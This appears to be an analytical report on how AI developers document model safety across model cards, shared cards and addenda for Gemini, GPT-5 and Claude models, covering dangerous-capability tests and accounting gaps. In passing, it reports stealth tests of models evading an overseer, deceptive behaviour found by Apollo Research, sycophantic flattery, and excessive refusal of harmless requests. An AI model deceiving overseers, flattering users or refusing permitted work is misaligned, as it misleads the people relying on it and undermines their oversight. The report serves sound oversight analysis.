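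It came closest in cybersecurity, where Google used two sets of exercises, ranging in difficulty from college student to experienced professional level. In one set, the model had to break into simulated servers on its own and find hidden information. The March version solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. In the other set, which covers reconnaissance, writing hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden, it solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

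Google sets one of its critical levels for cybersecurity at help that would cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. The model had not reached this level, but it had passed the lower alert threshold, and Google thought a revision might reach the critical level in the next few months. Google planned to test more often and sped up its work on protections.

Google did little new testing on the May update to the model, and the card explains why. Google's alert thresholds assume that capability rises fairly smoothly between regular tests. The March version had stayed below the thresholds for weapons, AI research and deceptive alignment, so Google ran no new tests in those areas and marked them "N/A" for the update. The March version had crossed the cybersecurity threshold, so Google repeated some of those exercises, and the update solved 5 easy tasks, 13 medium ones and the same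 4 hard ones. The card handles carried-over evidence well because readers can see which results belong to which version and why Google expected the March results to hold in the areas it didn't retest.

Google is less clear about the original release. In the May card, it writes that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. In April it had written that it ran evaluations "prior to release", but it omitted that phrase in May. The omission may be only copy-editing, since Google reworded much of the passage. But it is uncertain whether Google had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities when it released the model on 25 March, or had relied on its results for Gemini 2.0. If it relied on those results, the public could not check its argument, because there was no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

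The card also mentions outside testing but omits the results and the testers' names. In the section on weapons, Google says that both its own staff and third parties tested the model, but it reports "solely on internal evaluations". It adds that its staff do not run open-ended assessments of chemical risks, in which experts judge the model's free-form answers, whereas the third parties include chemistry in their work. The public evidence on chemical weapons therefore consists of multiple-choice scores, even though outside testers had run more probing tests.

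### The technical reports

In June, about three months after the public first had access to Gemini 2.5, Google published the technical report it had promised for the model. The report groups Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash into one family with the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. Google's promise is less definite than it looks because the company can change how often it owes a report by choosing which models belong to a family.

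Google kept releasing 2.5 models, including Deep Think, after it had finished the technical report. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, refers readers to that report for details of the generally available 2.5 models. A report published once per family will usually come out after the first model's release and too early to cover the last model.

It is unclear whether Google has kept the promise for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) highlights its own contents, which include more essential information about the Gemini 3 family than earlier cards had. The introduction to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) no longer mentions technical reports. Google has instead published long safety reports on the first flagship of each generation. These suit its promises to governments better than technical reports would, because those promises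 concern risks and tests, whereas a technical report may be mostly about design and performance.

### Dangerous-capability reports after May 2025

By 9 May, Google could link to the paper it had announced on its deceptive-alignment evaluations, in which Phuong and colleagues test models for stealth and situational awareness. In a typical stealth test, the model plays a customer-support agent that can close more tickets by breaking company rules, and it must do so without an overseer noticing. The situational-awareness tests require the model to work out facts about its own setting and use them, for instance by editing a configuration file that restricts its tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational-awareness challenges. The paper lets outsiders judge how hard the tests are, but it covers only one of the four risk areas, so it does not replace a regular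 report on new models.

Google published its next full account, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), in November, the same month as the model's card. Google had revised its framework in September, and the report covers a new risk, harmful manipulation, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. It treats misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims of its own, as an exploratory topic. Google released the report far sooner after launch than it had the Gemini 2.5 results, but still did not name its outside testers. Mowshowitz saw no reason for this, and pointed out that named testers could at least have confirmed Google's basic facts on the day of release.

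Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and described it in the model card as its most advanced model for complex tasks. According to Google DeepMind's safety page, the company's safety reports contain full results and its model cards contain summaries. In July 2026, five months after the release of 3.1 Pro, the only safety report on that page was for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro.

The May 2025 card shows most clearly how much a summary loses, because it contains both a summary table and a full discussion of the same tests. In the table, Google states without qualification that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the level at which it would substantially speed up AI development. In the discussion, Google's answer is "Likely no". It had no test designed for that level and argued indirectly from the model's poor performance on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a skilled person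 several hours. The RE-Bench result is also hard to interpret, because the table gives an average score of 0.73, on a scale where 1 is a good human solution, while the discussion puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. Google had corrected the figure in the table and may have overlooked the one in the discussion.

More seriously, the cybersecurity row of the table leaves out the card's most important finding, that the model had passed an alert threshold. The row gives only the solve rates and the conclusion that the model had reached no critical level.

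Summaries became more important in 2026 because Google released so many models between flagships. *Fortune*'s *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes how the company released one fast, cheap model after another that summer while its planned flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, remained unreleased. *Fortune* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google discarded internal candidates for the flagship because they did not improve enough on Flash.

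The cards kept up with this pace, and Google published them much more promptly than the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's index dates the Gemini 3.5 Flash card to 19 May and the Gemini 3.8 Flash card to 2 September, 106 days later. The index shows only the latest revision of each card, so the first versions came out on or before those dates.

The cards also lacked detail in places. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card states that the company has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety" and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on the model's limitations. A short card is reasonable for a small model as long as a larger model with a full report sets the upper limit on risk. But by September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's best performer on the benchmark index that *Fortune* cites. If Google reserves full reports for models with a flagship's name,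 its most capable model could be released without one.

Google has a mixed record on its April 2025 promise. It has published substantial dangerous-capability reports, and they have become longer. But they have followed its flagship generations, and the two large reports, for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, are eleven months apart. Google released at least six text models in between, so a "regular cadence" should have produced a report in that time.

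### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by its chief AI architect (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). At first, only trusted cybersecurity specialists could use it, through the Fairwind Program. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post.

The card's date in the index is also 13 October, though an earlier version may have been online at the restricted launch. The much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October 2026, so the specialists had the model before Google published the report in its present form. The report probably came out on 13 October, the same day as Google's post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). If so, the wider public had both a card and a full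 report on the first day, whereas in 2025 it waited three weeks for a card.

Publishing the report at the wider release is easier to defend than the long wait over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google restricted who could use Argon first. Google also said it would use these users' feedback to improve its safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. But they received Argon without its cyber guardrails, so that they could use its full abilities in defence, which meant that the least protected version was released before the report. Google could describe the early access as evaluation, for which California's law requires no report at launch. That description would be harder to defend in the case of Wiz, a security company that used Argon to find flaws in other people's software.

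In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz counts 14 pages in the card and 217 in the safety report, and approves of this split. Someone choosing a model can read the card, and a specialist who doubts its conclusions can check the evidence in the report. This works only when both are available, and readers of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card had no long report about the same model.

Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for help with major cyberattacks and with biological weapons. It had similar doubts about a lower-profile "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns the ability to evade human oversight. In 2025, Google had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough to be very dangerous. Its argument for Argon depends much more on safeguards, so the report has to show that they work.

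The Argon report covers biological and other mass-casualty weapons in more detail than the May 2025 card. The card spends about three pages on the subject, giving a definition of the critical level, multiple-choice scores, an expert assessment of free-form answers, and the verdict. The Argon report spends about twelve, including sections on how an attacker might use the model, tests by independent outsiders, and whether the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. A separate chapter covers how reliably the safeguards catch dangerous requests and how well they withstand attempts to get round them. In 2025 Google had only listed its types of safeguards.

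A longer card can still contain results that are hard to use. Mowshowitz complained that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also found that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever comparison favored Argon. His clearest example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Google also reports in the card that red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds" but does not give the thresholds, so readers learn only that Google decided to launch.

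Google explained in the longer report that it was providing more detail because capabilities were advancing quickly and managing the risks required "greater transparency and accountability to the public". Those rapid advances also meant that the report was useful for less time. About two weeks after Argon's general release, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, again for selected security experts first. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that, according to Google, Carbon builds on the same safety and security measures as Argon. The experts were due to receive Carbon in late October, but a version of Google DeepMind's index whose newest entry is from 5 November has no card for it. Google thus seems not to require a card for a restricted release.

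Shared safeguards are only part of a safety argument. Carbon scored 71% on a benchmark for fixing software vulnerabilities, compared with 68% for Argon, and Google already had doubts about Argon's cyber abilities. This small gain on a defensive test is a reason to repeat the offensive tests, though it does not prove that Carbon is more dangerous.

Carbon went on sale to top-tier subscribers and paying developers in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Google released another model on 18 November, announced in its *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon replaces Argon. Google describes Neon's protections against severe misuse as equal to Carbon's. The 217-page report was about five weeks old when Neon was released. Its usefulness to a customer who moves from Argon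 to Neon depends on whether Google has tested Neon separately or shown which of Argon's results still apply.

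## One card for several models

Developers often launch related models together or within a few weeks of each other, and much of what they would write about each model is the same. Some publish a shared card for two or more models. Others write a card for each model but refer the reader to the card of another model in the same family for some of the content. Either way, the developer relies on evidence carried over from one model to another, and a customer who uses only one model has to work out which results apply to it.

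### Models launched together

OpenAI covered two reasoning models in one card, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. OpenAI's website dates the card 1 March 2024, which must be a mistake, because Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, put the release in April 2025. OpenAI ran most of the tests on both models and printed the results side by side, with the older o1 as a baseline, so readers can quickly compare them. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs also tested both. The smaller model, o4-mini, resists jailbreaks about as well as o3 but makes up more facts. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, its hallucination rate was 48%, against 33% for o3.

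OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is harder to use because it covers six named models very unequally. In ChatGPT, a fast model called gpt-5-main answers most questions, gpt-5-thinking answers the harder ones, and a program called a router chooses between them. When users reach a usage limit, smaller versions of both models take over. Outside programmers can also use a still smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-nano. The sixth, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses extra computation to reason in parallel.

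The table shows which models' results OpenAI reports, with the prefix "gpt-5-" omitted from model names. If a model is missing from a row, OpenAI neither discusses a result for it nor gives a reason for applying another model's result to it.

| Evaluation | Models with their own results | Models that rest on carried-over evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, jailbreaks, harmful requests with images | main and thinking, with main-mini, thinking-mini and thinking-nano in an appendix | thinking-pro, from thinking |
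| Sycophancy | main, thinking | thinking-pro, from thinking |
| Following the operator's instructions over the user's | main, thinking | thinking-pro, from thinking |
| Short factual questions | main, thinking, thinking-mini, thinking-nano | thinking-pro, from thinking |
| Health questions | main, thinking, thinking-mini | thinking-pro, from thinking |
| Social bias | main, thinking | thinking-pro, from thinking |
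| Deception when a task is impossible | thinking | thinking-pro, from thinking |
| Dangerous biology: capability | thinking, thinking-pro | None |
| Dangerous biology: refusals | thinking, thinking-mini | thinking-pro, presumably from thinking |
| Dangerous biology: filters | None | thinking, thinking-pro and thinking-mini, from tests for ChatGPT agent |
| Hacking: OpenAI's tests | thinking, thinking-mini | The others, through a verdict on the whole series |
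| Hacking: Pattern Labs' tests | thinking | None |
| Automating AI research | thinking, with thinking-mini on a programming test | None |
| Autonomy and scheming: tests by METR and Apollo Research | thinking | None |

The card covers gpt-5-main-mini least, with results only in the first row. ChatGPT users get this model when they reach their gpt-5-main limit, but OpenAI does not discuss how often it flatters them or invents facts. The card also does not evaluate the router separately, although the router's choice of model affects safety. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking.

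OpenAI discloses that it did not repeat its safety tests with the extra computation gpt-5-thinking-pro uses. It relied on the results for gpt-5-thinking, which it considered "strong proxies". It made an exception for biological capability, because gpt-5-thinking was already close to the High threshold and more computation could raise some scores. This is a sensible way to limit testing, since a small gain matters most near a threshold.

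The evidence on the biology filters comes from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. OpenAI reprints the figures, so readers don't have to look for them in another card. The first filter caught 96% of biology-related conversations, and the second caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. These results should mostly hold for GPT-5, which uses the same filters. But OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to give safe partial answers to some questions that o3 would have refused, so the second filter may have to judge more borderline text than it did in the tests.

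### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have identical weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers, automated filters that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a cybersecurity classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and at launch only vetted partners that defend critical software could use it.

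Anthropic chose which version to evaluate for each test. It used Mythos 5 to measure what the model can do and Fable 5 to measure what the public would experience.

| Subject | Version mainly tested | What this means for the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and AI research | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities behind its filters |
| Hacking ability | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, which takes over |
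| Strength of the cyber safeguards | Fable 5 | No bearing on Mythos 5, which lacks them |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Mythos 5 | Anthropic extends the result to Fable 5 |
| Alignment | Mythos 5, with a shorter investigation of Fable 5 | Anthropic expects Fable 5 to be similar |
| Ordinary skills | Both | Fable 5 matches Mythos 5 except where its filters trigger |

A shared card suits this case well because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters added. Anthropic therefore does not have to argue that one model is weaker than the other. The tests of Mythos 5 give a reasonable upper limit for the harm Fable 5 could do if someone got past the filters.

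The inference about alignment is a little less secure. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasons that Fable 5's alignment will be similar to Mythos 5's because they are the same underlying model. This is probably right for most conversations, since the filters do not change the weights. But Fable 5 can switch to Opus 4.8, and the results in the Opus 4.8 card are also relevant when it does. Anthropic did investigate Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and it added a section to the next version's card on the effects of falling back to another model.

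Accurate labels are essential when one model has two names. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promises that each section states which version it evaluated, but it uses the name "Mythos 5.1" for two versions. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards when explaining its test methods, and as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary. Customers get the version with the more permissive safeguards. At launch, a vetted biology laboratory could have the biology restrictions relaxed, but the programme for relaxing the cyber restrictions was not yet available. The test results show such a laboratory what the model can do, but not exactly how its own version will respond.

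### Cards that refer to a sibling's card

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from March 2026, is a fast and cheap model for jobs such as translation and classification. Google based it on Gemini 3 Pro, and its full safety case is spread over three documents. Google DeepMind's six-page *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for many sections, including training data, known limitations, acceptable use, the approach to safety evaluation, safety policies, and risks and mitigations. For dangerous capabilities, Google relies on tests of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and links to that model's card.

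Readers lose little by being referred to another card for acceptable use, because Google's general policy on prohibited uses applies to both models. The reference for known limitations is less helpful. Google lists hallucinations, a knowledge cutoff in January 2025, and occasional slowness or timeouts for Gemini 3 Pro. Slowness fits poorly with a model that Google sells for its speed, and the list omits what Flash-Lite loses by being smaller. Google also names jailbreaks as one of Gemini 3 Pro's main risks and notes an improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Flash-Lite card does not establish that Flash-Lite shares this improvement.

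Google ran automated content-safety tests on Flash-Lite itself. The new model's violations on image prompts fell by 21.7 percentage points compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the same kind of test, Gemini 3 Pro's violations rose by 3.1 points compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google judged the added violations not to be egregious. Google therefore could not have used the Gemini 3 Pro result to predict even the direction of Flash-Lite's change. Because the baselines differ, the figures do not show which new model is safer.

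Reused text can also introduce errors. Google gives three different baselines for Flash-Lite. The main safety table uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, its footnote names Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paragraph on red-teaming uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. The footnote is identical to one in the Gemini 3 Pro card, so Google probably copied it. OpenAI made a similar error in a section it added to the o3 and o4-mini card in April 2026, naming GPT-5.2 Thinking as the model under test but giving results for o3.

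### Reasons to share a card

One card can still reasonably cover several models. A joint report can satisfy the White House commitments if it covers each model properly, and the EU's code of practice allows joint reports in some cases.

Shared cards also make comparison easier. A developer that tests several models together can use the same questions, graders and settings for all of them. Someone choosing between o3 and o4-mini can use their shared card to compare them directly on dozens of measures. When a developer publishes separate cards months apart, its tests may have changed between them, as Google's had by its later Gemini cards.

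Covering several models with one card mainly saves experts' time. For the GPT-5 launch, more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming, nearly all of it on gpt-5-thinking. Repeating that for five more models would have been slow and expensive, and much of the work would have taught OpenAI little. Using experts on the model most likely to be dangerous makes sense if the results carry over to the others.

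### The argument from the strongest sibling

In the Flash-Lite card, Google DeepMind gives the main argument for applying one model's safety results to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its Deep Think mode for harder problems, was the company's most capable model and had reached none of the critical capability levels. Google's assessments showed that Flash-Lite was less capable, so Google concluded that Flash-Lite was unlikely to reach any of those levels either.

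This is a good argument for dangerous capabilities, because a model that knows less biology and reasons less well is usually less help to someone making a weapon. But a model that is weaker overall can still score higher on the relevant test, as Haiku 5.5 did on the RNA test.

In Pattern Labs' hacking tests, o4-mini succeeded in 34% of its attempts to find and exploit software flaws, compared with 29% for o3, and solved 9 of 13 medium-difficulty challenges, compared with 7 for o3. On most other hacking tests, o3 did better. OpenAI reports Pattern Labs' conclusion that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, but does not report one for o4-mini.

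In the second, more striking case, a smaller model outperformed a larger one. OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models on five simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. In 30 attempts at each network, gpt-5-thinking solved none without help, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of the easier networks twice. With hints, gpt-5-thinking-mini was also the first model to break into a harder network modelled on an online shop. OpenAI thought gpt-5-thinking probably did worse because it tended to write shorter solutions.

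Neither smaller model came close to OpenAI's High threshold, so OpenAI's overall conclusions held. But if the larger model had been just below the threshold, testing only that model could have missed a smaller one above it. If gpt-5-thinking did badly because it stopped too early, its score may understate what it could do with better instructions or software. Testing a smaller model can therefore also help check the larger model's result.

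The argument also doesn't help once the strongest model has reached a danger level, because a weaker model could be above or below that level. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology as a precaution and applied its biology filters to both that model and gpt-5-thinking-mini. Its account of the filters does not mention gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest model. That model may well be too weak to need them, but OpenAI should have said so and given a biology score to support it.

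The argument also fails for a variant stronger than the model already tested. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, Google ran full dangerous-capability tests because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think solved all 13 medium tasks on one set of hacking exercises, where the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 10. More importantly, it reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Google would have missed if it had relied on its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could not yet rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it added safeguards before release.

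### Refusals, honesty and alignment

A model's capability is a poor guide to how reliably it refuses harmful requests, how often it makes things up, or whether it behaves as its developer intended. These depend heavily on post-training and the safeguards around the model. A small model can refuse more or less reliably than a large one, depending on how much effort its developer put into training it to refuse.

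The smaller model sometimes does better than the larger one and sometimes worse. On biology prompts that specialists had designed to defeat safety training, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a safe answer 93.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 92.1%. On adversarial prompts, including some from red-teamers, that asked for unjustified conclusions about people in photographs, o4-mini refused 81% of the time and o3 92%.

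The expectation that smaller models hallucinate more failed within four months on one OpenAI benchmark comparison. In the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI explained o4-mini's poor result on PersonQA by noting that smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini also had the higher rate, 79% against 51% for o3. Four months later, the smaller GPT-5 model had the lower rate on SimpleQA, with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 40% for gpt-5-thinking. The smaller model hallucinated less because it declined to answer about half of the questions, which OpenAI could train it to do whatever its size. It did not know more, answering only 22% of the questions correctly, compared with 55% for the larger model.

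Alignment does not follow capability either. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most capable model, but in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Sonnet 5. If Anthropic had tested only Mythos 5.1 and applied the result to the two less capable models, it would have slightly overestimated misaligned behaviour in Opus 5 and underestimated it in Sonnet 5.

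### Fine-tuned versions and special settings

The GPT-5 card strongly supports Kevin Bankston's warning that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the original model. For its dangerous-capability tests, OpenAI made a "helpful-only" version of gpt-5-thinking, with custom post-training meant to stop it from refusing requests. Apollo Research tested both this version and the released one in situations designed to tempt them into deception. The released version acted deceptively in about 4% of runs and the helpful-only version in 28%.

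Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, show that the helpful-only version no longer refused requests but had nearly the same knowledge as the released version. The released version refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biology tasks. The helpful-only version carried them out and scored 0.975 out of 1 on a task about designing DNA fragments. Both versions answered five sets of biology questions, on which the helpful-only version scored between 11 points worse and slightly better than the released version.

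This is an extreme case, because OpenAI set out to remove the refusals and never released the result to the public. An ordinary version for programmers would probably differ much less. But the figures show that one version's results on refusals and deception do not automatically apply to another, even when the two have nearly the same knowledge.

The evidence is more mixed when the main change is a special mode for harder thinking. Google tested Deep Think as an optional mode of Gemini 3 Pro and reports, without giving figures, that the safety results were "consistent" with those for the ordinary mode. This supports OpenAI's decision not to repeat its general safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which also reasons in parallel, differed more from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reports that its violation rate on text prompts was 16.3 percentage points lower, but its score for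 following instructions safely was also 9.9 points lower because it refused too many harmless requests. Google had also given that model additional training, which may account for the difference. A developer that applies old results to a new setting should therefore state whether it changed only the setting or the training as well.

### What a shared card needs for each model

To judge one model from a shared card, a reader needs the following:

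1. How the models are related. Two versions with identical weights can share far more evidence than a large model and a small one, or a model and its fine-tuned version.

2. A table of which model took which test. Readers of the GPT-5 card have to assemble one from the text, the tables and an appendix. Anthropic's labels in each section are a good start, but a single table would be easier to check.

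3. A reason for each carried-over result, and how far the tested model was from the threshold. For Flash-Lite, Google states that it is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro overall but does not give the gap in hacking or biology. The gap in hacking matters because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity.

4. Separate results for each model on refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and hidden instructions, and at least a basic alignment test for any model with different training. Developers can automate most of these tests, so the cost of adding a small model is modest compared with expert red-teaming. OpenAI already does part of this in the appendix to the GPT-5 card.

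5. Which model and safeguards a customer will actually get, including any model that takes over at a usage limit or when a filter triggers.

Developers also need to keep the evidence for each model current after launch. OpenAI reported later changes to GPT-5 in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Once one model in a shared card changes, the card's original side-by-side comparisons may no longer hold.

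## Addenda for model updates

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and within days began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users excessively. In early May the company explained how the problem had got past its checks. Its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test that counted towards the launch decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI promised to announce later updates to ChatGPT's models, even when the changes were subtle, and to explain their known limitations, as it did for major launches.

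An addendum takes less work than a full system card because it reports only what changed since an earlier card. The developer usually repeats the automated tests of behaviour that retraining can easily alter, such as refusals of harmful requests, and reports the new scores beside those of the previous version. The addendum relies on the earlier card for most of the description of safeguards and red-teaming, and often for the dangerous-capability results. This is enough if the developer has retested whatever the update could have changed.

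### The October 2025 update to GPT-5

OpenAI published its first addendum to the GPT-5 system card in September 2025 for GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model trained for programming. A programming agent runs commands on its user's computer, so OpenAI had to describe protections that matter less for a chatbot, such as a sandbox that confines the agent and limits on its internet access.

The next addendum covered ChatGPT's default model. On 3 October OpenAI released a version that it had trained, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, 24 days after the release. The three-page document compares the October version with the 15 August version on harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmful requests with images, and short factual questions.

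OpenAI wrote two new tests for the update. One checks whether the model answers safely when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other checks whether it encourages an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on the mental health test and from 50.7% to 97.6% on the emotional reliance test. The way OpenAI chose the cases exaggerates these gains. It built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was likely to score low, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

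The October version also did better in ten of the eleven older categories of harmful request and on all four groups of jailbreak prompts. It did worse on extremism, falling from 93.3% to 92.5%, and in two of the six image categories. The addendum has no section on dangerous capabilities. That is defensible, since teaching a chat model to respond better to distressed people is unlikely to make it more capable in biology, but a sentence saying so would have shown that OpenAI had considered the question.

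### A small loss of accuracy

The addendum's last table shows that the new version answered fewer of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and made up more answers. OpenAI does not discuss this result. The table's last column gives the size of each change in standard errors, which measure how much a difference would typically vary by chance alone.

| SimpleQA | 15 August version | 3 October version | Change | In standard errors |
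|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 1.8 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.49 | 0.52 | +0.03 | 2.7 |

For two shares p₁ and p₂, each measured on n separate questions, the standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n). With 4,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.011 for both rows. A difference of two standard errors or more arises by chance about one time in twenty, so the fall in accuracy could be noise, but the rise in hallucinations, about 120 additional wrong answers, probably is not.

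Three details could change this verdict. OpenAI describes SimpleQA as a set of four thousand questions but does not state how many it ran, and with fewer than about 2,100, the rise in hallucinations would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard. OpenAI also rounded its scores to two decimals, so the unrounded rise could be from two to four points, or 1.8 to 3.6 standard errors. Finally, OpenAI presumably asked both versions the same questions, which would strengthen the finding because two versions of one model tend to get the same ones right. If they differed on one question in five, the standard error would be only about 0.007, and the rise would be more than four standard errors.

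The two rows also suggest where the new hallucinations came from. If both rates are shares of all questions, the August version declined to answer about 5% and the October version about 4%. Most of the new hallucinations would then be on questions the model used to answer correctly, and the rest on questions it used to decline.

The lower SimpleQA score doesn't make the update a mistake. SimpleQA consists of hard questions, and many people would accept slightly worse trivia answers from a model that responds far better to a user with psychosis. But after the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations of its updates, and readers of this addendum have to find this limitation in the table.

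### GPT-5.1 and the tests that disappeared

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* on 12 November 2025, the day it released the models. Instant is the fast chat model, and Thinking is the slower reasoning model. The addendum is four pages, hardly longer than the October one, but it reports more openly on results that got worse.

Some of the losses were in areas that the October update had set out to improve. GPT-5.1 Instant gave unacceptable answers 11.7% of the time on the mental health test, up from 5.6% for the October version, and 5.5% of the time on the emotional reliance test, up from 1.4%. It still did far better than the August version on both. OpenAI reported the decline, promised further work, and added early measurements from live use. In live use, the new model seemed slightly better than the October version on mental health and slightly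 worse on emotional reliance, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result.

The live measurements are useful because they can differ from the test results. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the emotional reliance test but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the improvement. The company explains that its tests consist of near-worst cases, typically very long conversations in which an older model has already misbehaved. An update may therefore make a model safer for most users even if it increases the risk to the few in the most serious trouble.

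OpenAI's summary of the harmful-request results is more favorable than its figures. It calls the new models "comparable" to their predecessors, with "light regressions" in GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking in ten of thirteen categories, higher in two and the same in one. If each change were as likely to be up as down, ten or more falls out of twelve would occur about one time in fifty. Some of the falls look small only because the scores are high. In the category for sexual content involving minors, the share of unacceptable answers roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 9.9%. For instructions on self-harm, which OpenAI does not list among the regressions, it rose from 2.1% to 5.0%. OpenAI does not give the number of test cases, so outside readers cannot tell which of these changes are real.

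The addendum has no hallucination test, so a customer who noticed the SimpleQA result in October could not learn two weeks later whether the new model had recovered or gotten worse.

A sycophancy test is also missing, which is stranger. OpenAI included one in the GPT-5 card, a few months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, but neither of the two addenda that followed for the default chat model repeated it. The test mattered for GPT-5.1 because, as 9to5Mac recalls, OpenAI promised "warmer, more natural answers". The tests of emotional reliance and mental health cover some of the gravest harm a flattering model can do, but they would not catch a model that praises a poor business plan.

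OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1 covers dangerous capabilities in one paragraph, without scores. The company continued to treat the models as High in biology and chemistry and kept the matching safeguards. It says tests of nearly finished versions showed that the models had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but readers cannot see how far below the threshold the models were.

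In August 2025, Anthropic documented Claude Opus 4.1 in an addendum to the Claude 4 system card. Its safety policy at the time required a full new assessment only for a model notably more capable than the last one assessed, and Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 was not. It still repeated tests of dangerous capabilities, refusals and alignment, and published the results beside those of Opus 4, so readers of the short addendum did not have to take that judgment on trust. Anthropic has since moved away from addenda, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 its own card about two months after Opus 5.

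In December 2025, OpenAI also documented GPT-5.2 in an update to the GPT-5 card. This update was considerably longer and included scores for dangerous capabilities and a new hallucination test. That test used different material than SimpleQA did, so it could not show whether OpenAI had reversed the October loss.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a model's hallucination rate starts at 49% and rises by 1.5 percentage points with each update. On a test of 4,000 questions, each rise is about 1.3 standard errors, so a developer that compares each version only with the previous one could truthfully report no significant change every time. After four updates, the rate would be 55%, more than five standard errors above the start. Comparing each version with the original would have shown a significant increase by the second update.

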